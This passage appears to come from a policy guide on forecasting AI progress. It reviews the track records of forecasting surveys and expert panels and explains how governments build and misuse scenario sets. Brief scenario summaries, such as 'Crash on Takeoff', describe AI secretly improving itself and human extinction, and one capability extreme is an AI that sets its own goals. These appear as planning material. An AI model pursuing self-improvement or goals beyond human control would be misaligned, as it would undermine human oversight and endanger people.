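| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly close, but the near-perfect figure for FrontierMath combines two opposite errors. While people were answering, OpenAI announced a model called o3 and reported that it had solved about a quarter of the problems. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards. People were right to revise sharply but went slightly too far, perhaps partly because OpenAI had measured the score itself. In Epoch AI's own tests, which were used to settle the forecasting question, o3 solved less than 19%.

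Among the benchmarks, forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, partly because many respondents reasoned from companies' motives. They expected companies to keep quiet about high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny, but companies published them. Some respondents made the same argument about biological and chemical weapons, where the median forecast gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating from medium to high. OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI thinks the larger mistake there was underestimating how much a model could help someone with only basic training, because a company's reluctance to report would have applied to every kind of risk.

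The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the three companies were at roughly $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same multiple applied to $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. The outdated figure therefore accounts for some 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents had extrapolated two- or threefold growth.

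Respondents were also overconfident about revenue. They could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges did so on the five benchmarks, which is respectable, but only 58% did on revenue. An official who receives an 80% range for an AI company's sales should probably widen it before using it, mostly by raising the upper end.

### Why short and long timelines scored alike

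Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly lower on the benchmarks than those who expected them later. If the two groups were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 39% of the time.

One explanation is that the two camps disagree less about test scores than about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Much of their disagreement is over whether a model that does well on benchmarks is close to doing a job. On FrontierMath, at least, people with short timelines tended to forecast higher scores, but higher forecasts were not consistently more accurate in 2025. Results were above the median forecast on Cybench and OSWorld and below it on SWE-Bench. A modest difference in forecasting skill could also have gone unnoticed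 with only five benchmarks and one year of results.

Suppose two advisers tell the ministry that the best model will score 80% on a coding test next year. One expects AI to take over research by 2029. The other expects this after 2045, because he thinks the test leaves out the hard parts of research, such as choosing which problem to work on. The model then scores 80%. Both advisers gave that result the same probability, so it gives the official no reason to believe one over the other about 2029. She would learn more from something they disagree about, such as whether a laboratory lets AI choose its experiments and gets good results.

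The 2022 tournament supports the same conclusion over a longer period. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their views on catastrophic risks by 2100, and all the correlations were close to zero. A good record of predicting next year's scores is useful, but it is little help in judging whose picture of 2040 is right.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Most of the 2025 results fit that remark, but revenue was almost twice what even this enthusiastic group had expected. AI Digest has also opened a survey for 2026, and its year-end forecasts cannot be given final scores yet.

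### LEAP and the Millennium problems

The largest current record is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025 and plans to run for three years. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe 339 experts who answer a set of questions each month and explain their answers in writing. For most quantities, the experts give low, median and high estimates, so that the institute can separate each expert's uncertainty from disagreement between experts. The two were about equally large.

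The Forecasting Research Institute lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers on the panel, plus 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public for comparison. Only 20 of the industry members work at leading AI companies. Predictions hardly differed between professions, so they don't support the common belief that economists doubt AI and engineers oversell it.

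In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by various dates. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of these seven mathematics problems since 2000. By the time of the survey, mathematicians had solved one, without AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median forecasts of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

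One solution in 25 years is a rate of 0.04 a year. If solutions kept arriving at random at that rate, the chance of at least one would be about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The panel's forecasts for 2027 and 2030 almost match these figures, as if AI would add nothing to the historical pace before 2030. Probably few of the experts reasoned exactly this way, but many of those with low forecasts cited how rarely anyone had solved these problems.

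Those with high forecasts often cited a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, and gave a timeframe of "a year or year and a half". Press reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Most of those with low forecasts either did not mention him or dismissed what company heads say. One of them quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems.

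LEAP's members came to expect a somewhat larger effect from AI over the following months. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about AI's effect on society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts who answered both times moved from 7.86 to 8.06 on average. Superforecasters moved about twice as far, from 7.50 to 7.89, which is close to the experts' earlier average. In the same survey, the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence, defined to cover only non-physical work, was 2050.

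Forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a Millennium problem to be solved soon either. In June 2026, their median answer to *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered and the question requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that as many as 10,000 AI agents, working on different parts of the Navier–Stokes problem, had proved that the equations can break down. *OpenAI says it cracked one of math's grand challenges* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had begun only about a week earlier, after hearing rumours that Anthropic was about to announce a solution. The rumours were partly wrong, though they helped bring about a solution. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University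 had used several models from Anthropic and OpenAI to solve related problems and one portion of this one. Hassabis was right about the problem and only about two months out on the date, but a rival solved it first.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, followed on 20 November. Alpöge had found it with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. The next day, two organizations that maintain the checking software and its library endorsed the proof, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

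### What the Riemann proof can show about a forecaster

A forecaster is *calibrated* if the things she gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. A single event cannot test that. The median expert who said 10% by 2027 may have been calibrated, and this may have been the one time in ten. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 20 unrelated events, there is an 88% chance that at least one will happen, and people will remember that one.

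The proof does help the official compare forecasters. Take one panel member who gave a 50% chance by 2030 and another who gave 10%. The likelihood ratio is 5, so if she trusted them equally beforehand, she should now think it 83% likely that the first understands AI in mathematics better. She has learned much less about which of them to trust on employment or electricity. She also can't multiply by 5 again for the Navier–Stokes proof, because LEAP asked only about the first solution, and both cases involved similar models and one of the same mathematicians.

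Experts and superforecasters underestimated all four AI results in the 2022 tournament, and Cotra's January 2026 forecasts for software turned out much too conservative. These misses suggest that people who forecast AI's technical abilities have tended to underestimate them, though the misses have a common cause and so are not five or six separate pieces of evidence.

The wording of the question complicates the scoring. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, gave 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he attributes the 2% to the prize rules. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians before the institute will consider a solution. Mayland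 concluded that only a proof published by the end of 2025 could count in time. His 2% therefore mostly reflected the rules, not scepticism about AI. For 2030, where the rules mattered less, his probability was twice the median expert's.

LEAP's text is looser than the prize rules. It requires credible reports by the Clay Institute that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, have found a solution, and five specialist mathematicians decide what "substantial" means. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, called the announcement of the Riemann proof "a moment of enormous historic significance" and added that a rigorous human understanding of it would be arduous to reach. That could be enough for a yes on LEAP's question. If the prize rules apply instead, the answer for 2027 will be no, because neither proof will be two years old, as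 those rules require, before the autumn of 2028.

Forecasters are often graded by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. Mayland's 2% forecast will score 0.0004 if the answer is no and 0.96 if it is yes. He could therefore get either score for the same AI progress, depending on how the organisers read one sentence.

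LEAP has already had one near miss of this kind. In mid-2026 it asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The order did not count because the models had already been released, but it would still have mattered to a foreign ministry that lost access to them.

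### Where the errors fell

Forecasts that pool many people's judgement are generally good. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which the forecasts broadly matched how often events occurred but were systematically biased in some important areas. Forecasts about AI have erred in different directions depending on the subject. Technical results tended to arrive sooner than people expected, while public concern rose much less than they expected. Revenue beat the forecasts even though it also depends on the public, so it is too simple to conclude that technology moves fast and society moves slowly.

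Enthusiasts have a poor record on dates. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small tally of prominent predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and marked four as missed, including Musk's. The tally covers the loudest claims, which are likely to fail more often than quieter ones. The one correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

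Sceptics did no better. In August 2026, Scientific American reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week before. That may well have been fair as a report on the week's news, and the article did credit AI with its first major advance on the distribution of primes. But a reader who took it as a forecast was wrong within about three months. Also in August 2026, the forecaster Robert de Neufville revised his own sceptical judgement in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. He had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He thinks that was probably true when he wrote it, and that the models are now close.

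Discounting every forecast is therefore not a safe default for the ministry. If an official had halved every forecast in the 2025 survey to allow for hype, her figure for public concern would have fallen from 2% to 1%, closer to the outcome of about 0.6%. But her figure for revenue would have fallen to $8 billion, further from the $30 billion the companies were about to reach.

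## How to build a set of scenarios

Since past forecasts about AI have missed in both directions, the ministry needs a plan that can cope with several outcomes, and it first has to work out what those might be. If its officials write down the first four futures that occur to them, they will probably get four versions of the latest news. A more orderly procedure has eight steps:

1. Fix the decision and the date.
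2. List the factors that could affect the result.
3. Pick out the *critical uncertainties*, the factors that matter greatly and whose course is unknown.
4. Set the range of each, from one plausible extreme to the other.
5. Combine the values.
6. Discard the combinations that contradict themselves.
7. Choose a few that contrast strongly.
8. Write each one out, including how the world gets there.

Britain's Government Office for Science has gone through these steps for AI. More than 70 experts took part in workshops and reviews for its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), mostly in a rush before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* updated that set in June 2026.

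### From a decision to its uncertainties

The scenarios' end date should depend on the decision. The ministry's computing centre would open in 2029, but the officials' first four scenarios stop in 2030, so they cover little more than the centre's first year. If the machines are to last six years, the scenarios should run to 2035. The British office chose 2030 for all policy areas, and it encourages departments to write their own more specific versions.

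In 2023 the office and its experts listed 27 uncertain factors and grouped them into five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how much countries cooperate. They used four trends they thought more certain, such as a few companies staying at or near the front, as background for every scenario, much like Wack's predetermined elements at Shell.

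CFG began its AI scenarios with 25 factors and kept nine, chosen to be as independent of one another as possible. It dropped public backlash, which would matter mainly by making a treaty or a halt to larger models more likely. It also dropped job losses, because they depend largely on how well AI can work alone. The British office, however, treated job losses as a separate uncertainty in 2026. The right list depends partly on who will use it, and a department that pays unemployment benefits needs to know about job losses whatever causes them.

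For each uncertainty, the office then described two plausible extremes for 2030. In the 2023 set, the extremes for capability were systems that respond only when called on, under human oversight, and an early general intelligence that sets its own goals.

### Combining the extremes and discarding some

Five uncertainties with two extremes each give 32 combinations. The office cut these to 13 partly by *morphological analysis*, a method of listing the possible values of several factors and finding those that cannot occur together. Its staff tested each extreme against every extreme of the other four uncertainties, 40 pairs in all. Ruling out a pair would eliminate the eight combinations that contain it.

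Checking pairs of values instead of whole combinations saves more effort as the number of factors grows. CFG's nine yes-or-no factors give 512 combinations but only 144 pairs. The 2026 British set has six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5, which give 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs. The office says it used the same method as before, but it doesn't report a new count of combinations or a new vote.

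Assumptions can slip in unnoticed at this stage. CFG discarded every combination with these three features:

- one developer is at least a year ahead of all others
- the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one
- no international safety agreement exists

CFG judged that these could not all be true, but they can be if the leading developer is Chinese, because then no American developer is ahead. Taken literally, CFG's rule removed a large Chinese lead from the set of scenarios without any argument against it. If officials write down why they discarded each combination, their colleagues have a chance to catch this kind of mistake.

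CFG also left out any future in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, exist without large-scale misuse. It did so because misuse matters more to policymakers and the set had to stay small, "not because it is unlikely." Open models lead to misuse throughout the set because of CFG's priorities, so readers can learn little from that pattern about open models themselves.

### What the vote selected and what the scenarios leave out

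Experts voted on the 13 remaining combinations to help identify five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting". They did not vote on likelihood, so a probable scenario could be excluded for resembling another on the shortlist, and an improbable one included because it was instructive. If all 13 had been equally likely, the final five would have had a combined probability of 38%. The office does not estimate likelihoods in the 2026 set either, and whether scenarios should carry probabilities at all is disputed.

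Both sets also leave out any new action by the UK government, which makes them useful for testing policy. If a scenario already included a British law on AI, an official testing her own proposal in it could not tell which of the two had helped. But every scenario therefore assumes that the government does nothing to steer AI before 2030, a condition the Government Office for Science itself called implausible.

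In 2023 the office went further and deliberately excluded largely benign futures, because most of the experts thought that only policy could bring them about. The set's five troubled futures therefore don't show that AI will probably turn out badly. The scenarios do include actions by other governments. In one from 2026, the United States takes control of the most advanced systems through a partnership with its leading companies. The ministry should likewise separate choices its own government could make from events it has to prepare for. One of its four scenarios, in which governments deliberately slow AI down, mixes the two if its own government is one of them.

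### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The table lists each 2023 scenario above the 2026 scenario that replaced it. A higher score means more of the thing named, so a 5 for safety means very safe.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints (2023) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | – | 3 |
| Slow Burn (2026) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
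| AI "Wild West" (2023) | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | – | 2 |
| Open Frontier (2026) | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI (2023) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | – | 1 |
| Augmented Growth (2026) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce (2023) | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | – | 1 |
| Transformation Economy (2026) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge (2023) | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | – | 2 |
| Take-Off (2026) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

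The uncertainties barely changed. The office separated job losses from use, moved constraints such as computing power under capability, and renamed several headings. But it rewrote all the evidence and stories, and it had to move the ranges. By 2026, AI agents were completing long tasks with little human help, so the old minimum for capability was no longer plausible for 2030. The lowest score, 1, now stands for systems that automate many digital tasks but cannot drive scientific breakthroughs on their own.

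The scores in the two sets are therefore not comparable. The Wild West scored 3 on capability and its successor scored 1, partly because the office decided the new scenario should show a slowdown. A reader who saw only the numbers might think the office now expected less capable AI.

Even the new minimum scenario, Slow Burn, already looks out of date on mathematics. In it, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 but is still limited at producing novel insights. Three months after the office published that description, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Slow Burn could still be right about strategy or negotiation, where nobody can check an answer the way they can check a proof.

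The Government Office for Science's largest change was to add Augmented Growth, a scenario in which AI brings an economic boom and most workers keep their jobs, to balance the risks in the others. To make room, the office merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off, which removed the only scenario in which AI was very capable but little used. In the 2026 set, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more scores at least 4 for use. The office acknowledges that high capability could coexist with low use, but none of its scenarios describes this. Dwarkesh Patel describes such a future when he remarks that models become impressive quickly and useful slowly.

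After three years the questions still applied, but the ranges were out of date. The ministry could keep its list of uncertainties and check every few months whether events have passed either end of a range. A set of scenarios can also go out of date while people are still writing it. CFG took eight months from first building its scenarios to finishing the text, and it had to rewrite one ending after Chinese developers released competitive open models.

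### Other ways to build a set

The full procedure takes months. A small team with one decision to make may do better with a *two-by-two grid*, which combines the two most important uncertainties to give four scenarios. The ministry could ask whether foreign suppliers will keep selling it the best chips, and whether its researchers will need computers in the country or can rent them abroad. Each combination of answers would call for a different building, or for no building. The grid works poorly when the two uncertainties move together, because two of the scenarios are then nearly impossible. It can also fail to help the team decide if the team chooses the obvious uncertainties, as Shell's French company did.

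A forward story starts from today and describes what would plausibly happen next year, then the year after. Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021, is one example, and *AI 2027* is another. This approach suits people who need to know what has to happen first. Officials who try it may discover, for example, that connecting a building to the grid takes longer than constructing it. But each story covers only one future. To cover several, CFG drafted its scenarios year by year and gave some of them the same opening years, until an event separated them. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the five resulting scenarios.

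In a role-play exercise, people act as companies or governments and respond to one another's moves, while a referee decides which moves are possible. The exercise is most useful when the outcome depends on reactions, such as a rival country answering an export ban by seizing a supplier. Each run produces only one scenario, which depends heavily on who is playing, so organisers should repeat the exercise several times with different people.

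Scenarios can also supply the questions for a forecasting exercise. In spring 2023 Metaculus worked with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had just called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI, to gather about 20 forecasters and specialists for two days. The organisers had written four scenarios for 2030, based on how suddenly AI would take off and how far companies and countries would cooperate:

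- The Pause Perdures: society holds AI at roughly the level of GPT-5.
- Gatekeeper: an international body runs the only superintelligent system and helps to prevent rivals.
- Accelerando, Diminuendo: people hand more and more decisions to competing AI systems, and by 2030 the human population is falling sharply.
- Crash on Takeoff: a company secretly uses AI to improve AI, and humanity is extinct by 2030.

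The specialists listed developments that would push the world towards each scenario and ranked them, and the organisers turned the top twenty or so into forecasting questions, many of them conditional. The participants thought it 90% likely that AI agents would improve the software that lets them act, but only 67% likely if the US government restricted models from calling themselves through their own programming interface. They gave that restriction a 7% chance by 2027. With these figures, the organisers could estimate the effect of a campaign for the restriction, which they could not have done from a story alone. A campaign that raised its chance to 27% would lower the overall chance of self-improvement by 0.20 × 23, or 4.6 percentage points.

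The estimate is shaky, though, because only five or six people answered each question on average. Participants also gave a 5% chance to both the restriction and export controls on strong models happening, and in that case put the chance of self-improvement at 60%. For the chance under the restriction to average 67%, it would have to be about 85% without export controls. Either the export controls account for most of the reduction, or the medians are inconsistent because so few people answered.

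The Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* takes a similar approach, linking two scenarios for 2035 to Metaculus questions about their milestones. Both scenarios come from a programme called Existential Hope, so they are probably better guides to what its members want than to the range of what could happen.

### Searching for scenarios by computer

Workshops are slow to repeat, and the people in them may favour futures that feel familiar. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, October 2026) presents a program that searches for scenarios instead. An analyst describes the actors, what each wants, which events can occur and what each event requires. The program then finds one sequence of events for every distinct ending it can reach within a fixed number of steps, but it does not rank the sequences by likelihood.

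Their definition of "distinct" is useful even without the program. Two scenarios count as different only if they end differently on the factors the analyst has chosen. If the ministry has chosen only the speed of AI progress, a stall caused by a stock-market crash and a stall caused by a chip shortage would be the same scenario. But the crash would probably make chips cheaper and the shortage would make them more expensive, so the officials should add chip prices to their list.

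The program also rejects any sequence that ends in the future the organisation already expects, because a scenario is supposed to challenge its readers. The expected future is therefore left out on purpose, as benign futures were from the 2023 British set.

In one example, Abdelwahed and colleagues gave the program the relations between six countries on 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, each either at war or not, which makes 32,768 possible combinations. With five events allowed, the program reached eight of these combinations, and five pairs were at war in at least one of them. By January 2026, three of those five pairs had fought (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten had.

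Someone who picked five pairs at random would include all three wars about 2% of the time. But the researchers already knew which wars had followed when they chose the countries and wrote the rules, and they do not present the exercise as a test.

Their study of shipping shows the limits more clearly. For the Suez Canal, the program found the diversion of container ships that began in December 2023, but it missed the factory stoppages that followed at Tesla, Volvo and others, because reaching them took more than five events. For the Panama Canal, it found that ships would divert but gave a blockage as the cause, when the real cause was drought. The shipping company Maersk responded by moving cargo across Panama by rail, which could not appear in any scenario because it was not on the list of possible events.

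### Faults to look for in a set

If people can rename the scenarios "slow", "medium" and "fast" without losing anything, the set covers only one uncertainty. Convergence Analysis' *Threshold 2030* describes a conference that gave 30 economists, policy experts and forecasters three scenarios, ranging from modest improvements in AI to powerful general agents. That suited a meeting about how economic effects depend on capability, but the ministry also needs scenarios that vary the supply of chips, because it would plan differently for fast progress if chips were scarce than if they were plentiful.

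The 2026 British set has two contrasting scenarios at each of its two slower speeds but only one at the fastest, which is also the least safe in the set. Readers therefore can't separate the effects of very capable AI from the effects of unsafe AI. In the 2023 set, the two scenarios with the most capable AI had different safety scores, 1 and 4.

Readers are tempted to treat a comfortable middle scenario as the forecast. When this happens, colleagues start calling it the base case and budgeting for it, although nobody has estimated its probability. Augmented Growth could easily be treated this way because it is third of five, its AI is moderately capable, and it has top ratings for safety and cooperation. The office partly guards against this by giving Transformation Economy the same level of AI capability but recession-level unemployment. The ministry could also write an even number of scenarios,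 or make sure that the middle one contains something its minister would strongly dislike.

People tend to describe the scenario they prefer in more detail. A simple check is to count the words, dates and named organisations in each scenario. In the Metaculus write-up, only The Pause Perdures has a full, dated story, in which terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians and the scandal leads to a treaty. It was also the scenario closest to the Future of Life Institute's campaign. The group working on it may simply have produced a story worth printing, but readers will find that future easier to picture than the other three.

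A set of scenarios can also lean heavily towards one kind of event. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios behind one American list of emergency capabilities were about terrorism. They suggest stating in advance the dimensions on which scenarios will vary, then writing a scenario for every combination. But when several scenarios fitted the same combination, they chose the more severe, and they acknowledge that most of their scenarios resemble Take-Off more than Slow Burn.

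Users can introduce a similar bias by choosing only some scenarios from a balanced set. Britain's health department kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and dropped both scenarios in which progress slows. It reasoned that advanced AI would exist and that the question was how Britain would use it. The autumn's results in mathematics make that assumption look more plausible than it did in June. But a financial crash or a war over chip supplies could still slow progress, and the department would then have no scenario on which to base its plans.

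The last fault is to leave no room for a future outside the set. The signs are that people force each surprise into whichever scenario fits least badly, or that the probabilities of the written scenarios add up to 100%, as the ministry's do. The "Progress stalls" scenario describes only one kind of stall, though its title could cover them all.

An influenza pandemic topped Britain's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but as Mengesha and colleagues note, the preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading the disease, as they did with COVID-19. The ministry could add a fifth line, "something else", give it a few percentage points from each of the other four, and record in advance what kind of news would raise its probability.

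## Why one scenario comes to seem more likely than it is

People who use a balanced set of scenarios seldom keep a balanced view of them. Within a few weeks the ministry's officials may talk about one scenario as the future and treat the rest as exceptions, although they have learned nothing new about AI. The obvious explanation is that they hope for that scenario, but a vivid story or the way a list divides up the possibilities can also mislead an official who doesn't care how AI turns out.

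### How detail makes a story convincing

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend all diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports average estimates of 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

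Every future that contains both events also contains the suspension, so the combination cannot be more probable than the suspension alone. To rate it higher is to commit the *conjunction fallacy*. Two other questions produced the same pattern, including one about a flood, which 245 students answered:

| Event in 1983 | Estimate for the event alone | Added cause | Estimate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
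| The US and the Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |

The best-known example is Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate whom Tversky and Kahneman invented. Most students thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and an active feminist than that she was a bank teller. Critics replied that people might take "bank teller" to mean a teller who is not a feminist, but this cannot fully explain the effect, which persisted when each student saw only one of the two descriptions. Collins's *Debating the conjunction fallacy* quotes a reply to the critics that gives average ranks of 3.3 for the feminist bank teller and 4.4 for the plain bank teller on a list of five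 possibilities, with 1 as the most probable. The forecasters in Istanbul also saw only one version each, as the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out.

But no forecaster in Istanbul contradicted himself, and those who rated the suspension alone may not have thought of Poland. If so, their lower estimate was the mistaken one, and the detail helped by reminding the others of a way the suspension could happen. An official who gives a detailed AI story a 10% chance after giving its outcome only 5% has made a mistake somewhere, but she may need to raise the 5% rather than lower the 10%.

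Detail is especially persuasive when it supplies a cause. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey, and 58% wrongly thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the question paired Mr F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated Mr G., the error rate fell to 29%. Motives have a similar effect. Students read about a convicted smuggler under a new police investigation and ranked what he might have done. Those given "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police" ranked it as more likely than other students ranked "killed one of his employees". In the same way, "a company hides its best model so that rivals can't copy it" may seem more likely than "a company hides its best model", although the first covers only one of the possible reasons for hiding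 it.

A reader who finds each step of a long story likely may conclude that the whole story is likely too. Suppose a story has AI take over AI research in eight steps: companies find enough electricity, they train larger models, those models learn to run experiments, and so on. If each step has an 80% chance, given that all the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17%. For the story to have an even chance, each step would need a probability of about 92%.

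Multiplying the chances of each step can also make a story seem too unlikely, unless each chance is estimated given that all the earlier steps have happened. Suppose there is a 75% chance that AI research is going well in general, in which case each step has a 95% chance, and a 25% chance that it is going badly, in which case each step has a 35% chance. Each step, taken alone, has an 80% chance. But the chance that all eight happen is about 50%, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. A critic who multiplies eight separate estimates of 80% gets 17%, which is far too low.

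Each detail that people put into a scenario may have less than an 80% chance of coming true. In *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis*, Wicke, Dhami and colleagues asked 40 Turkish students in December 2015 to write scenarios of what would happen if Turkey banned Syrian refugees from entering. The government decided to do so a few weeks later, so the researchers could check the forecasts in the students' first scenarios against the next six months of news. On average, 45% of a student's forecasts came true. If three such forecasts were independent, all three would come true about 9% of the time. However, the students were not specialists, and the researchers counted a forecast as wrong if they found no report of the event.

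Asking for counts instead of percentages can reduce the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in the health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of students gave the second group the higher figure. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25% did. The rate fell to 11% when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55. An official could imagine 100 possible versions of the next five years, then count how many contain the whole story and how many contain its ending, however it comes about.

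### Plausible and probable

Scenario writers usually ask people for plausible futures, partly so that they don't have to think about odds. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested whether the word "plausible" has that effect. They showed 264 people with university degrees diagrams of the forces behind two figures, monthly COVID-19 deaths in England and the median British house price. Each person then gave a high and a low value for a date some months ahead. One group gave "probable" values, another "plausible" ones and another "surprising" ones.

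For house prices, which stood at about £264,000, the average gap between the high and low values was roughly £76,000 for "probable", £91,000 for "plausible" and £193,000 for "surprising". The difference between "probable" and "plausible" was small but statistically significant for house prices, and not significant for COVID-19 deaths. In both cases, "surprising" produced much wider ranges than either of the other words.

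The plausible ranges were a little wider on average even for COVID-19 deaths, so the experiment does not prove that "plausible" and "probable" mean the same to everyone. The participants were members of the public who spent about 20 minutes online, whereas scenario teams argue for days. Still, a ministry that asks its experts for plausible extremes may receive little more than the probable ones. The British government's 2023 scenarios used plausible extremes for 2030, and by 2026 AI had already exceeded their lowest level of capability. A narrow idea of what was plausible could be one reason, though such a fast-moving subject would have been hard to predict anyway.

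People reading a finished scenario may also confuse "plausible" with "probable". When Derbyshire and colleagues asked participants what these words and "surprising" meant, everyone could tell "surprising" from the other two, but some distinguished less clearly between "plausible" and "probable". A minister who hears that a scenario is plausible, meaning only that nothing rules it out, could easily conclude that her officials expect it.

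### Imagining an outcome

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, even without a detailed story. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some of 97 students to imagine that Jimmy Carter had won and the others to imagine that Gerald Ford had. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did (Carroll, 1978, *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*). Carter's eventual win doesn't explain this difference, because the two groups differed in what they had imagined and not in what they knew about the candidates.

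Carroll's second experiment had a weaker result. He asked 93 students to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good one were more likely to predict that the team would reach a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better record of wins and losses. In both experiments, he also asked some students to explain the imagined event, which made no further difference. He concluded that people judge how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind, and that having just pictured it makes this easier.

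Imagining an experience can change behaviour as well as opinions. *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance* (Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter, 1982) describes a study in which researchers went door to door in an American city to talk about cable television. Some householders heard about its benefits, and others imagined themselves enjoying them. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47% of the second.

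The effect can reverse when an event is hard to picture. In a later experiment by Cialdini's group, students who tried to imagine having a disease with vague symptoms came to think they were less likely to catch it. Among the ministry's scenarios, a takeover of AI research has laboratories, machines and a moment when the staff realise what has happened. In a stall, test scores rise a little more slowly each year and some investors lose patience. The officials could therefore underestimate the likelihood of a stall just because it is harder to picture.

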